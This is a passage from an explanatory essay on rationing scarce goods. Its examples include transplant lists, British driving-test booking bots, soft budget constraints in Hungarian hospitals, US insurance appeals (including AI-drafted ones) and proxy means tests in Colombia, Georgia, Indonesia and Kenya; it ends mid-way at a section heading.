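### Several lists at once

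A patient can also register at several transplant centres, much as Texas developers applied to connect at several sites. Only 2.2% of US heart candidates did so. Of these, 80% received a heart and 0.9% died while waiting, compared with 73% and 5.9% of patients registered at one centre.

Those figures overstate the benefit of multiple listing. A patient has to survive long enough to add a second centre, which lowers the group's death rate whether or not the second listing helps. Anagnostides and colleagues also note that healthier patients cope better with the extra evaluations and travel. Comparing patients by the distance between their centres gives somewhat better evidence that the second listing itself matters. Of the patients whose centres were more than 1,000 nautical miles apart, 86% got a heart, compared with 76% of those whose centres were within 20 miles. Among those who received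 one, the median wait after the second listing was 52 days for the distant pairs and 92 for the close ones. A distant centre draws on different donors, but listing there also takes money, sometimes for a private plane.

Limiting each patient to one listing would remove this advantage. Anagnostides and colleagues think that would be fairer, but warn that urgent or hard-to-match patients may do better on several lists.

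### Booking bots and British driving tests

Claimants join a list early or twice to get places for themselves, but when places can change hands, other people start collecting them to sell. Britain sells practical driving tests online on a first-come, first-served basis, with no AI deciding who gets one. The operator, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), has charged £62 for a weekday test since 2009, though it puts the cost of providing one at about £86. The reported wait rose from five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025.

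In Barzel's queue, waiting uses up the difference between the official price and the clearing price. Online, a booking takes seconds, so whoever books first can keep that difference. Resellers used bots, programs that search the site and book automatically, to take driving-test slots as they appeared. They booked under the licence numbers of real learners, sometimes without the learners' knowledge. A customer booked any test, and the reseller then swapped it for the better slot. Some learners paid up to £500. In a public call for evidence, 31% of those who answered the question had used a reseller. Driving instructors and booking firms also answered it, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part, so the share among all learners may be much lower.

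Swaps between learners rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, when they made up 17% of all tests. Instructors made some of these swaps to put forward the pupil who was most ready, so not all were sales. Web requests reaching the site's bot protection rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to 50 million a day in September 2025. Bot developers got round one important countermeasure in less than a day.

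Scarcity also led ordinary learners to book places they did not want. At the Inverness test centre, learners with bookings lived 133 kilometres away on average. Some were probably students living nearby, but others had taken any free slot in the hope of moving it closer to home. The National Audit Office concluded that DVSA could not determine true demand, nationally or by region.

DVSA began by policing accounts. It closed 880 business accounts between January and September 2025 and capped swaps at 30 per test, then at 10. In 2026 it changed the booking rules:

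- From 31 March, a learner could change a booking twice instead of six times.
- From 12 May, DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* (2026) confirmed, only learners could book or change their own tests.
- From 9 June, learners could move a test only to the three centres nearest to the original booking, as reported by Jervis, in *New driving test changes arrive to battle the backlog*.

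DVSA also banned automated searching of the site. Its *New driving test booking rules* reports that the agency had suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers and closed off seven business accounts that were still trying to book.

Early results are mixed. Between the end of March and the end of July, the number of centres showing a 24-week wait fell from 182 to 143, according to DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026). The official waiting time fell from 22.1 weeks to 20.7. But the median time between booking a test and taking it rose from 9.0 weeks to 11.1.

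The official figure is the first week of the booking calendar in which at least 10% of slots are still free, not the time that people wait. The calendar runs for 24 weeks, and the National Audit Office observed that shortening it to 18 would have cut the reported wait from 22 weeks to 18 without adding any tests. The median wait is closer to what learners experience. DVSA had expected it to rise as the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests closed, which suggests that the bots had been moving some learners forward, often for a fee.

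Extra supply also explains part of the fall in the official figure. DVSA had 157 more examiners in July 2026 than a year before, and ran over 120,000 more tests in the first four months of the financial year than in the same months of 2025. By October the wait was below 20 weeks (Jervis, *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*). DVSA credits the new rules with only part of the fall, and its figures do not separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra examiners.

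Under the rules, instructors can no longer see which tests are available, and several complained that they could not plan lessons around them. DVSA is working on a way for learners who need support to appoint someone to deal with their booking.

### Removing the advantage of speed

In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (2019), Hakimov, Heller and colleagues propose dropping first come, first served. They began the work after Germany's foreign office approached them about resellers who were charging up to $500 for free appointments at its consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai.

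Under their system, the office collects applications for a day and draws lots in the evening if there are more applications than slots. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw. Applying quickly no longer helps, and a reseller can no longer cancel a slot held in a false name and instantly rebook it for a customer. Applying through a reseller gives a customer the same chance as applying directly, so customers have no reason to pay for it.

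Preventing resale requires both making slots non-transferable, with names checked, and ignoring booking speed. If slots cannot change hands but speed still counts, people will hire fast bookers to act for them. If speed does not count but names are not checked, a reseller can enter many invented applicants in the draw and sell the winning slots. In laboratory tests, resellers made steady profits under first come, first served when demand was high. Under the daily draw, fewer than 20% were still trying by the final round, and they made no profit. Some participants refused to buy from a reseller even when the price was below what the slot was worth to them, which Hakimov and colleagues interpret as an attempt to discourage resale.

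Britain has mostly restricted the transfer of driving-test slots, but it still gives them to whoever books first. By August, DVSA required identity checks and the learner's consent for swaps. Many learners log on at six on Monday mornings because they mistakenly believe that all new slots appear then. Hakimov and colleagues' argument implies that a learner still has a reason to pay someone with a bot, so the ban depends on DVSA detecting the bots.

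### Lotteries, waiting lists and refusals

Flats and donor organs vary more than driving tests do, so an allocator also has to think about who gets which one. Suppose a housing office has one flat to let each month, equally likely to be north or south of a river. Its list has 24 households, 12 who work on each side. A flat is worth 10 to a household if it is on the side where they work and 4 if it is on the other, and each month of waiting subtracts 0.5.

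If households can refuse offers and keep their place, the household at the top of the list will turn down a flat on the wrong side. It should get a suitable flat in about two months, so waiting is worth 10 minus 1, or 9. The office offers the refused flat to the next household that works on that side. Every flat goes to a household it suits, although the office may have to make several offers.

Now suppose a household that refuses a flat goes to the bottom of the list. Refusing means waiting about two more years, a loss of 12, so the household accepts a flat on the wrong side of the river. Half the tenants end up on the wrong side.

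A lottery for each flat does no better than the list. Nobody gains by joining years early, since time on the list earns nothing. But a household that refuses an unsuitable flat will wait two years on average for its next win, so it accepts the flat anyway. Waits also become unpredictable. With a 1 in 24 chance each month, 13% of households would still be waiting after four years, while the list serves everyone after about two.

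The office can improve the lottery by making each household choose one side of the river in advance and enter only for flats there. If the two sides are equally popular, every household picks the side where it works. But if 18 of the 24 households work in the north, one of them can cut its expected wait from 36 months to 14 by entering for the south, and some will. The learners who booked tests in Inverness faced similar odds.

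| Rule | Flats that suit the tenant | Time to a flat |
|---|---|---|
| List, free refusals | All | About 24 months |
| List, one offer | Half | About 24 months |
| Lottery for every flat | Half | 24 months on average, 13% over 48 |
| Lottery, one side chosen in advance | All if demand is even | 24 months on average, 13% over 48 |

Matching households to suitable flats is not the only aim, and strict limits on refusals have the advantage of housing the most desperate households sooner. Suppose one household is staying comfortably with relatives and loses only 0.1 for each month it waits. If it refused an unsuitable flat and was sent to the bottom of the list, it would lose 2.4 and then have an even chance of a suitable one. It therefore refuses, and the flat passes to a household that urgently needs housing. The limit thus also gives the most desperate households more of the unsuitable flats.

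Refusals can also waste donor organs, which deteriorate while the next centre decides. US transplant centres accept under 1% of heart offers. The largest, with more than 30 new patients a year, accept 0.85%, and the smallest, with fewer than 10, accept 1.25%. Large centres receive far more offers and can wait for lower-risk hearts.

The regional organisations that place donor kidneys may skip patients on the ranked waiting list if an organ might go to waste. They did so for 2% of kidneys in 2020 and 18% in 2023, according to figures cited by Anagnostides and colleagues. A patient who has banked years of waiting gains nothing from them when the kidney goes to someone lower on the list. Refusals alone do not explain the increase in skipping, because the organisations had other motives, including reducing their own work, and the number of discarded organs rose over the same period.

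Anagnostides and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that compulsory acceptance could improve heart allocation, but only alongside a better ranking. The housing example shows why. If the office already knew where each household worked, it could offer only suitable flats, and a ban on refusals would do no harm. Anagnostides and colleagues consider a milder rule more realistic, under which centres would earn credit for accepting organs or lose it for turning down too many usable ones.

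Making places non-transferable stops resale, but it also blocks useful exchanges, such as a learner who is not ready giving an early test to one who is. Putting returned places into a draw prevents resale without wasting them, but the winner may not be the person who needs the early date. DVSA still lets learners swap tests directly and counts each swap towards the limit of two changes.

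## Appeals, exceptions and the soft budget constraint

A quota or waiting list restrains claimants only if they believe the allocator will keep to it, and allocators often do not. On appeal, insurers approve treatments they first refused, and ministries pay the debts of hospitals that overspend. Claimants notice, and some begin to plan on getting more than the rule allows.

### An expectation of rescue

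*The soft budget constraint syndrome in the hospital sector* (Kornai, 2008) explains that Kornai's term "soft budget constraint" describes a claimant's expectation of rescue, although it is often taken to mean the rescue itself. A limit is softer when the claimant thinks a rescue is more likely, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. That probability rises as claimants see others rescued. It is also higher for a hospital with political connections, or for one so specialised that no other could take its patients.

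Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint from loss-making state factories, but his *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish version of a 2014 essay, also covers households. A rescue can be a cash grant, a debt write-off, a tax cut or an increase in a controlled price. For a patient or benefit claimant, the nearest equivalent is an overturned refusal.

### Why the funder pays

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin published the best-known model of the soft budget constraint in 1995. In an invented example, a hospital asks a ministry for 10 million to build a new wing. The money runs out with the wing half built, and finishing it will take another 10 million. The finished wing would be worth 14 million to the public.

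If the ministry refuses, it loses the 10 million it has already spent. If it pays another 10 million, it gets something worth 14 million and its total loss falls to 6 million, so paying is the better choice at that point. But the whole project cost 20 million and produced 14 million, so the ministry should never have started it.

The ministry would not have started the wing if it had known that it would overrun. The model therefore assumes that some wings cost 10 million, finish on time and are also worth 14 million, and that only the hospital's director knows which kind the hospital is proposing. The ministry can announce that it will never pay for overruns, but directors can predict that it will want to pay once one happens.

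Suppose a director gains 2 from a finished wing, in reputation or better working conditions, and loses 1 if it stands half built. The director then benefits on average from starting a doomed project whenever the chance of rescue is above one third. If the ministry always pays, every director with a doomed project will apply. The public gains 4 million from each sound wing and loses 6 million on each doomed one, so the ministry loses money on average once more than 40% of the projects are doomed. It may then stop funding new wings, including the sound ones.

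Dewatripont and Maskin showed that small, separate funders can solve this. Suppose the first funder has only 10 million, and a second one must pay for the overrun. The first funder then has to share the proceeds, so it has less reason to supervise the builders. If weaker supervision reduces the value of the finished wing from 14 million to 9 million, nobody will put in another 10 million. Directors can foresee this, so they do not start the project. But a sound project that has bad luck may not find a second funder either.

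*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the theories and compares them with other commitment problems, in which keeping a promise stops being worthwhile after it is made. A government may rescue a failing organisation because it has already spent money on it, but also to protect the organisation's suppliers or to keep voters happy.

The model fits some medical decisions closely. If an insurer approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions and the patient will lose the benefit of the first 10 without the last four, the case is much like the half-built wing. But most refusals come before any treatment, so the insurer risks only a dispute by holding firm. When it gives way, it is usually because a reviewer has a particular patient's file and perhaps new evidence, while the cost of approval falls on people the reviewer will never meet.

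### Rescued hospitals in Hungary

Kornai tested the idea on Hungarian hospitals, where officials made the decisions without AI. The state carried out large rescues of 38 institutions in 1996 and 30 in 2002, and 16 institutions were in both.

He also followed 42 hospitals that were in financial trouble in mid-2002, meaning that their overdue debts to suppliers exceeded 3% of their annual spending. Central or local government rescued 36 of them, wholly or partly, in that year alone. None of the 42 closed until 2007, when the government closed five or merged them into other hospitals. Among all hospitals, the share in trouble fell to 9% at the end of 2003 and rose to 40% by the end of 2006. (Kornai chose the 42 by their mid-year accounts because hospitals delay spending and bring forward income to improve the December figures.)

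The spending began because patients understandably wanted more attention and newer drugs, and doctors wanted to provide them. Hospitals let the debts build up and looked to local government to cover them, and local government looked to the central government. In Norway, hospitals overspent when local bodies ran them and again after the central government took over.

These figures fit Kornai's account but do not prove that hospitals overspent because they expected a rescue. A hospital whose insurer pays too little for each patient will fall back into debt after every rescue, whatever its director expects. The closures of 2007 are slightly stronger evidence, because the share of hospitals in trouble fell to 30% that year, but closing five troubled hospitals lowers the share even if the others don't change how they spend.

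### Missing knowledge or weak incentives

Some economists think Kornai misidentified the cause of the problem. Skidelsky contrasts him with Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge it needed, while Kornai stressed that it could not give people the right incentives. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism*, are closer to Hayek. They trace the problem to what people can know when they make decisions outside a market, and not fundamentally to misaligned incentives.

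Boettke, Candela and Truitt argue in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, following Ludwig von Mises, that nobody can work out the best use of resources without market prices. In the example of the hospital wing, the ministry knew that the finished building was worth 14 million, but a real ministry has no such figure because patients do not buy the wing's services at a market price. It may be unable to tell a doomed project from a sound one even after the money has run out. In Boettke and Candela's account, state firms that cannot earn profits compete for resources instead. They create shortages so that they can use soft constraints to turn their control of those resources into money. A manager with a store of scarce steel, for example, can trade it for favours.

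Soft budget constraints do not seem to be rare in market economies, as they should be if missing prices were the main cause. Kornai found studies reporting them in hospitals in several countries, including Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Hospitals are an imperfect test, because governments and insurers set many of their prices. The bank rescues of 2008 are a better one, because banks deal in assets with market prices.

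Another test is to compare claimants that the funder knows equally well but has different reasons to help. Italian research cited by Kornai found that hospitals had softer budgets when their local politicians were allied with the party that controlled the money. A ministry presumably knows at least as much about its allies' hospitals as about others. Sergei Guriev similarly argues in *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* that officials prop up failing state firms because selling them would mean admitting their own failure, which is a problem of incentives rather than knowledge.

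Still, the Dewatripont–Maskin model needs both causes. The ministry would not end up rescuing doomed wings if it could spot them at the start and refuse them, or if it could keep its word, which would put directors off applying. Boettke and colleagues note that growing computing power has encouraged some economists to reconsider central planning. Software that predicts need or cost well would help the ministry before it spends the first 10 million, but it would not make a later refusal believable, because by then rescue is the better choice even when the ministry knows everything.

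### Refusals that insurers reverse

A refusal that is often reversed on appeal is also a soft limit, and it can change what people ask for. Suppose a clinic would gain 100 from a treatment that the insurer approves at first review only 5% of the time. Sending the request costs the clinic 10 in staff time, and an appeal costs 20. If appeals never succeeded, the request would bring in 5 on average, less than it costs to send, so the clinic would not send it. If half of all appeals succeed, appealing a refusal is worth 30 on average after its cost. The request then has an expected profit of 23.5, so the clinic sends it even though it expects the insurer to refuse it at first review.

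The best records of appeals come from the United States, where insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that insure many older Americans. These plans refused 7.7% of requests wholly or partly. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but they report all their refusals in one total, so the figures do not show whether AI refusals are overturned more often.

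Appeals are much rarer in the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), where people buy their own insurance. The marketplace figures in the table come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* and KFF's release for the previous year. They cover refusals to pay for treatment, whereas the Medicare figures cover requests for approval in advance.

| Programme | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded, wholly or partly |
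|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2019 | 7.5% | Over 80% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| ACA marketplaces, 2023 | About 1% | 44% |
| ACA marketplaces, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |

People contest refusals most in the programme that reverses them most, as the soft-budget idea predicts. However, success rates do not explain all the differences in how often people appeal. Traditional Medicare patients appealed far more often than marketplace customers, although they won slightly less often. Appeals in Medicare Advantage also became more common between 2019 and 2024, while the success rate stayed above 80%. Patients may have been slow to learn how often appeals succeed, or appealing may have become easier.

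The evidence that soft limits lead people to ask for more is weaker. Medicare Advantage plans received 1.7 approval requests per member in both 2019 and 2024, but that count also depends on how many services need approval, and UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, had shortened its list. A comparison of insurers hints that softer limits do bring more requests. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals and received 2.9 requests per member, while Kaiser reversed 51% and received 0.6. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors have less need to ask, and the two insurers may require approval for different services.

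Large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, which is lower than earlier figures, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplaces for requests made in advance. The 2025 figures exclude smaller insurers and urgent requests, so they do not show that Medicare Advantage became stricter after 2024.

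### Exceptions in transplant rankings

Transplant centres can ask for exceptions when they believe the standard score understates how urgently a patient needs an organ. In the United States, patients waiting for a liver are ranked mainly on blood tests, which can miss the danger from an early cancer. Reviewers can give such a patient a higher score, using written criteria and their own judgement, without AI.

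An exception of this kind moves other patients down the list but costs the allocator no money. A patient whose centre obtains one overtakes others with the same blood results. If every centre obtains exceptions for its patients, the advantages cancel out, as they did when all the steel factories padded their orders, and the higher scores no longer identify the most urgent cases.

In 2019 the US liver transplant system replaced its regional review boards with a national one. The usual score for liver cancer patients, which had risen every three months, became a set number of points below the median score of recent recipients. Centres therefore have less to gain by arguing over individual cancer patients, though they can still argue that a case is unusual.

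### Errors that nobody contests

Some appeals correct the refusal of a claimant who met the criteria, while others are requests to waive the criteria. An allocator that grants only the first kind keeps its limit intact, because it gives out nothing it had not already promised. If it abolishes both kinds to look firm, every wrong refusal becomes permanent.

Suppose an insurer refuses 800 of 10,000 requests, and 300 of those refusals are wrong. Then 100 people appeal, including 80 who were wrongly refused. Reviewers reverse nine in ten of the wrong refusals they see and, by mistake, one in five of the correct ones. So 76% of appeals succeed, but 228 people who qualify still go without.

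The high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage could hide a similar pattern. Since few people appeal, insurers reverse only about 9% of all refusals. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the insurer was wrong or the first request lacked the necessary documents. The refusals that nobody appealed may be sounder on average, as they are in the example, but treating them all as correct would be rash. A machine-learning model trained to copy the insurer's final decisions would treat them that way, and in the example it would learn from 228 mistakes and 72 corrections.

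There is also a case for softness where the claimant really has overspent. Kornai cites Karen Eggleston and Yu-Chu Shen's finding that American hospitals under less financial pressure could more easily adopt expensive but better treatments, which may have reduced deaths. He declines to recommend a blanket rule for or against rescuing hospitals. He observes that closing a hospital hurts identifiable people at once, while the benefits of discipline arrive later and are spread across all taxpayers. The same imbalance favours people who appeal over those further down the list.

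### Appeals written with AI

Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable now use language models to draft appeals against refusals by US insurers. In the clinic example, an appeal cost 20 and was worth making only if it had at least a 20% chance of success. If a program reduces the cost to 2, an appeal is worth making whenever the chance is above 2%.

Suppose everyone the insurer refused now appeals. The reviewers reverse 270 of the 300 wrong refusals and 100 of the 500 correct ones. The success rate of appeals falls from 76% to 46%, but the number of people wrongly left without treatment also falls, from 228 to 30. The insurer could complain about the 100 people who got treatment they did not qualify for and the eightfold increase in the reviewers' work. Those complaints would be stronger than a claim that the lower success rate proves AI is producing frivolous appeals.

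There is little evidence yet on which of these effects is larger. People appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so the early tools had made no visible difference. The reports for 2025 do not settle the question, because insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number they received.

AI help should be most valuable when an appeal fails because a document is missing. A program that tells a patient which test result is missing helps give the reviewer new information, but one that only writes a more persuasive letter does not. Once everybody has a persuasive letter, reviewers can learn little from how well someone argues. An allocator can respond by basing the appeal decision on medical records rather than the covering letter or, better still, by asking for missing records before it refuses.

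### Limits that claimants believe

When the budget for exceptions is fixed, each claimant's chance of a rescue falls as more of them seek one. If the ministry sets aside 10 million a year for overruns, it can finish one hospital wing. If three wings run over and the ministry picks one at random, each director has a one in three chance of a rescue. Directors would not start a project they can't finish without a rescue if their chance were any lower, so at most three would start one, whereas all of them would if the budget were unlimited.

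But the ministry would still gain 4 million by going over the budget to finish a second wing, so the same commitment problem returns. A separate body that cannot borrow or ask for more money should hold the fund, and the fund should pay only for exceptions. If it also paid for corrections, a patient whom the insurer wrongly refused in December would go without because other people's appeals in March had used up the money.

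Hungary tried a gentler version in 2004. The national insurer paid hospitals in full up to a yearly ceiling and at declining rates above it. The number of hospitals in financial trouble rose from 12 at the end of 2003 to 36 a year later and 53 in 2006. Lower payments did not stop hospitals from treating more patients than the insurer would fully fund, and hospitals that ran into debt were still likely to be rescued.

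When criteria are published, claimants have less to bargain over and reviewers can tell a correction from an exception. Published criteria have not reduced disputes much in Medicare Advantage, however. From 2024, plans had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those existed. Plans refused 7.7% of requests that year, up from 6.4% the year before, and still lost four in five appeals. Clear criteria cannot help when the first request lacks the necessary records, and claimants who know the criteria can write their requests to fit them.

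Fining an allocator each time it loses an appeal gives it a reason to be careful the first time. At present, an insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment costing 1,000 saves about 907 on average, if the refusal has the typical 9% chance of reversal. The fine would have to be about 9,800 to remove that gain. If every patient appealed and reviewers reversed nine in ten wrong refusals, a fine of about 110 would be enough.

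The fine therefore has to change as appeals become easier. Suppose the insurer pays a fine of 9,800 for each reversed refusal, and AI then leads everyone to appeal. If reviewers mistakenly reverse one correct refusal in five, each correct refusal costs the insurer an average of 2,160 in fines and treatment, while approving the request costs only 1,000. The insurer would do best to approve every request, so the limit would disappear.

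Independent review avoids some of this difficulty. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer, which does not happen in Medicaid managed care or the marketplaces. A US government inspector suggested that this may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to consider appeals more carefully, which may explain why they reverse more refusals. This is plausible, but differences in the programmes' patients, treatments and rules could also play a part.

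Other remedies target the claimants. Some insurers exempt doctors from review after approving nearly all their requests, for example at least 90%. Doctors who want to keep the exemption have a reason not to send doubtful requests, though the insurer sees less of what exempt doctors do. Kornai wanted hospital rescues to come with cost-cutting and consequences for whoever had caused the trouble, but six managers in the Hungarian rescues kept their jobs throughout.

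## Changing the data that an eligibility score reads

Besides appealing a score, a claimant can alter the data before the score is calculated. Proxy means tests are vulnerable to this because they estimate a family's living standard from things it can hide, sell or leave off a form. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Hospitals and insurers have similar opportunities when a patient's treatment or diagnosis determines who gets an organ or how much an insurer receives.

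### When altering a score pays

Claimants will alter a score if the benefit is worth more to them than the change costs. Suppose an agency scores need from 0 to 100 and gives a benefit worth 300 to everyone who scores at least 60. Each extra point costs a claimant 30, perhaps in bribes or in the trouble of hiding a motorbike at a cousin's house. A claimant will add up to ten points, so everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 reaches the threshold. Someone at 57 spends 90 to get the benefit, while someone at 48 would have to spend 360 and does not try.

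The agency sees a suspicious number of claimants scoring exactly 60 and raises the cut-off to 70. People with true scores below 60 would now have to add more than ten points, so they give up, and the benefit again goes only to those the agency wanted to help. But genuine claimants with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to inflate their scores too. If their true scores are evenly spread, they spend 150 on average, half the value of the benefit.

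Some claimants may also find it harder to alter a score, because they know nobody at the agency or cannot read the form. If each point costs them 60, they can afford to add only five. Those with true scores between 60 and 65 then miss out on a benefit the agency meant them to have.

| True score | Cut-off 60, 30 a point | Cut-off 60, 60 a point | Cut-off 70, 30 a point | Cut-off 70, 60 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
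| 52 | Pays 240, gets benefit | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| 57 | Pays 90, gets benefit | Pays 180, gets benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| 62 | Gets benefit free | Gets benefit free | Pays 240, gets benefit | No benefit |
| 67 | Gets benefit free | Gets benefit free | Pays 90, gets benefit | Pays 180, gets benefit |

No single cut-off works for both groups. A cut-off of 65 would admit the right people among those who pay 60 a point, but it would also admit anyone above 55 who pays 30 a point.

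### Colombia after officials learned the formula

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring urban families from 0, the poorest, to 100. A score of 47 or below qualified a family for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed families about their homes, schooling and earnings, and software from the central government calculated the score using a fixed formula, without AI. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records for about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

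Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect benefits, show no such gap. Better targeting does not explain the gap, because the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant.

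Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the scores on record. Whoever was cheating had therefore usually changed the answers, from which the program then calculated the score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all were recorded with the same schooling, earnings and possessions and a score of 31.

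Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers that looked copied. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey. The method finds only crude copying and would miss a family that hid its fridge, so 415,000 is not an estimate of all the cheating.

The single-day case suggests manipulation by officials more than by families, since all 45,000 records had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. The jump at 47 was larger where elections for mayor were close, which suggests that local politicians were trading eligibility for votes. It was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers, although Camacho and Conover call that evidence only suggestive. The pamphlet made it very easy for officials to give a qualifying score to anyone they wanted to help, but qualifying became no easier for everyone else.

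### Second interviews in Georgia

Households can also change the data themselves. Georgia pays poor families a monthly cash benefit that falls in steps as their score rises, with a particularly large drop at 65,000. The score comes from a proxy means test that does not use AI. A family that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new interview after a year.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, describe the family's choice with a formula. It will ask for another interview if

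p(1 − q)G − qL > C

where p is the chance that the new interview raises the benefit, q is the chance that the agency discovers false answers, G is the gain from a higher benefit, L is the loss from a penalty and C is the cost of asking. If G is 300, L is 600, p is one half and q is one tenth, the left side is 135 − 60, so the family asks if doing so costs it less than 75. If there were no chance of getting caught, it would ask at any cost below 150.

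Scores from first interviews were distributed smoothly around the 65,000 cutoff, but after reassessments they bunched just below it. About 10% of families just under the cutoff asked for a new interview, and the share was 20 percentage points higher just above it. Interviews that the agency initiated showed no such jump. Scores also did not bunch at 57,000, where the benefit drops by only a third as much as at 65,000.

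The recorded changes suggest that many families that asked for a new interview did more than correct errors, though some requests may have been honest, and a family that narrowly misses a large benefit has the most reason to ask. Families that asked were much more likely than those the agency chose to reassess to report at the second interview that they no longer had livestock. Their answers about land and housing quality, which are harder to hide, did not change. Families correcting mistakes would probably have found some in those answers too.

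The families that responded to the cut-off were more often rural and slightly poorer than others with similar scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that their requests added at least 25% to what the state would otherwise have spent on the group. Some of that money went to people with a strong claim to assistance, even if owning cows had made them ineligible.

Georgia's records cannot show whether a family hid its cows or made itself poorer by selling them.

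### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

An experiment in Indonesia distinguished hiding assets from actually changing what a household owns. Every few years the government sends interviewers to about 25 million households and uses the answers to choose who gets benefits. For the 2015 round, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, randomly assigned different questions to different provinces. Interviewers asked some households whether they owned a flat-screen television and others how many rooms they had. A second pair of questions covered mobile phone SIM cards and toilets. The eligibility test was a conventional formula and used no AI.

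The government told people that the census would determine benefits but kept the formula secret. It did not use the added questions, but households had no way of knowing that and could reasonably expect the question about televisions to return in the next census.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 300,000 households what they owned. In provinces where the census had asked about flat-screen televisions, households were 15% less likely to report having one. About one household in nine owned one, so the fall was under two percentage points. A year later the effect had disappeared. The questions about SIM cards, toilets and rooms had no detectable effect on what people reported.

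Sales figures from shops covering 85–90% of the market showed no fall in television purchases. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from people underreporting to interviewers rather than buying fewer televisions. Phone company records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise.

These households had little reason to give up a television, because it was one item on a long list, nobody knew its weight, and the next census was three or four years away. People responded more strongly when they knew the rule. When Britain taxed houses by the number of windows, for example, owners boarded windows up. The Indonesian result is good evidence that a secret formula with many items does little to change what people buy, but it does not cover a published formula in which one asset counts for a lot.

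The households hid televisions from a survey that the government does not use to award benefits, perhaps because they mistook it for one that it does. The survey supplies data for the national poverty statistics, and governments usually build a proxy means test from surveys of this kind, so the next formula may be based on false answers.

### Kenya's health premiums

Kenya uses a proxy means test to set the price of public health insurance. The Social Health Authority (SHA), which took over the insurance in October 2024, charges salaried workers 2.75% of their pay. More than 80% of workers have no payslip, so SHA asks them about their homes, families and possessions, predicts their income with a machine-learning model and charges 2.75% of the prediction. The minimum is 300 shillings a month, or about $2.30.

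SHA released the list of variables and the form of the equation, but not the weights, after the country's ombudsman ordered it to respond to reporters. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with Africa Uncensored and the Guardian, rebuilt the model from the 2021 household survey that SHA had used. The model is a linear regression that multiplies each of 43 variables by a weight and adds the results, with separate weights for towns and the countryside. The reporters fitted it to 80% of the surveyed households and tested it on the rest.

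The model accounted for 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was correct for 16%. It underestimated consumption for most of the wealthiest households.

This pattern can arise even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose two families have the same roof, toilet, radio and schooling, but one lives on 12,000 shillings a month and the other on 28,000. The model predicts about 20,000 for both, so each owes 550. At 2.75% of their real incomes, the poorer family would owe 330 and the richer one 770. The less information the model has about a household, the closer its prediction is to the average.

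Developers of such a model can still choose which kind of error it makes more often. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government preferred overcharging poor people to undercharging rich ones. He argued that a rich person who pays too little will never complain, whereas a poor person who pays too much can appeal. But few people contest refusals even from American insurers. One Kenyan woman, Florence Atieno, appealed through an automated line while pregnant and struggling to pay, and SHA rejected the appeal without giving a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

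SHA rejects the criticism. It says that 92% of the informal-sector households it has assessed owe 850 shillings a month or less, and only 0.4% owe more than 3,500 (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It also argues that the old insurer's charges were worse, since a person earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5%, while a person earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17% (People Daily, *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*).

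A flat rate of 2.75% is fairer than that if SHA knows what people earn. In a worked example by Africa Uncensored, a farming family that earns 11,000 shillings is predicted to earn 18,500. Its premium would be 509 shillings, or 4.6% of its real income, close to the old 5%. The family would also count among SHA's 92%, because that figure measures what households owe, not whether they can afford it.

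### How much a Kenyan family can gain by hiding things

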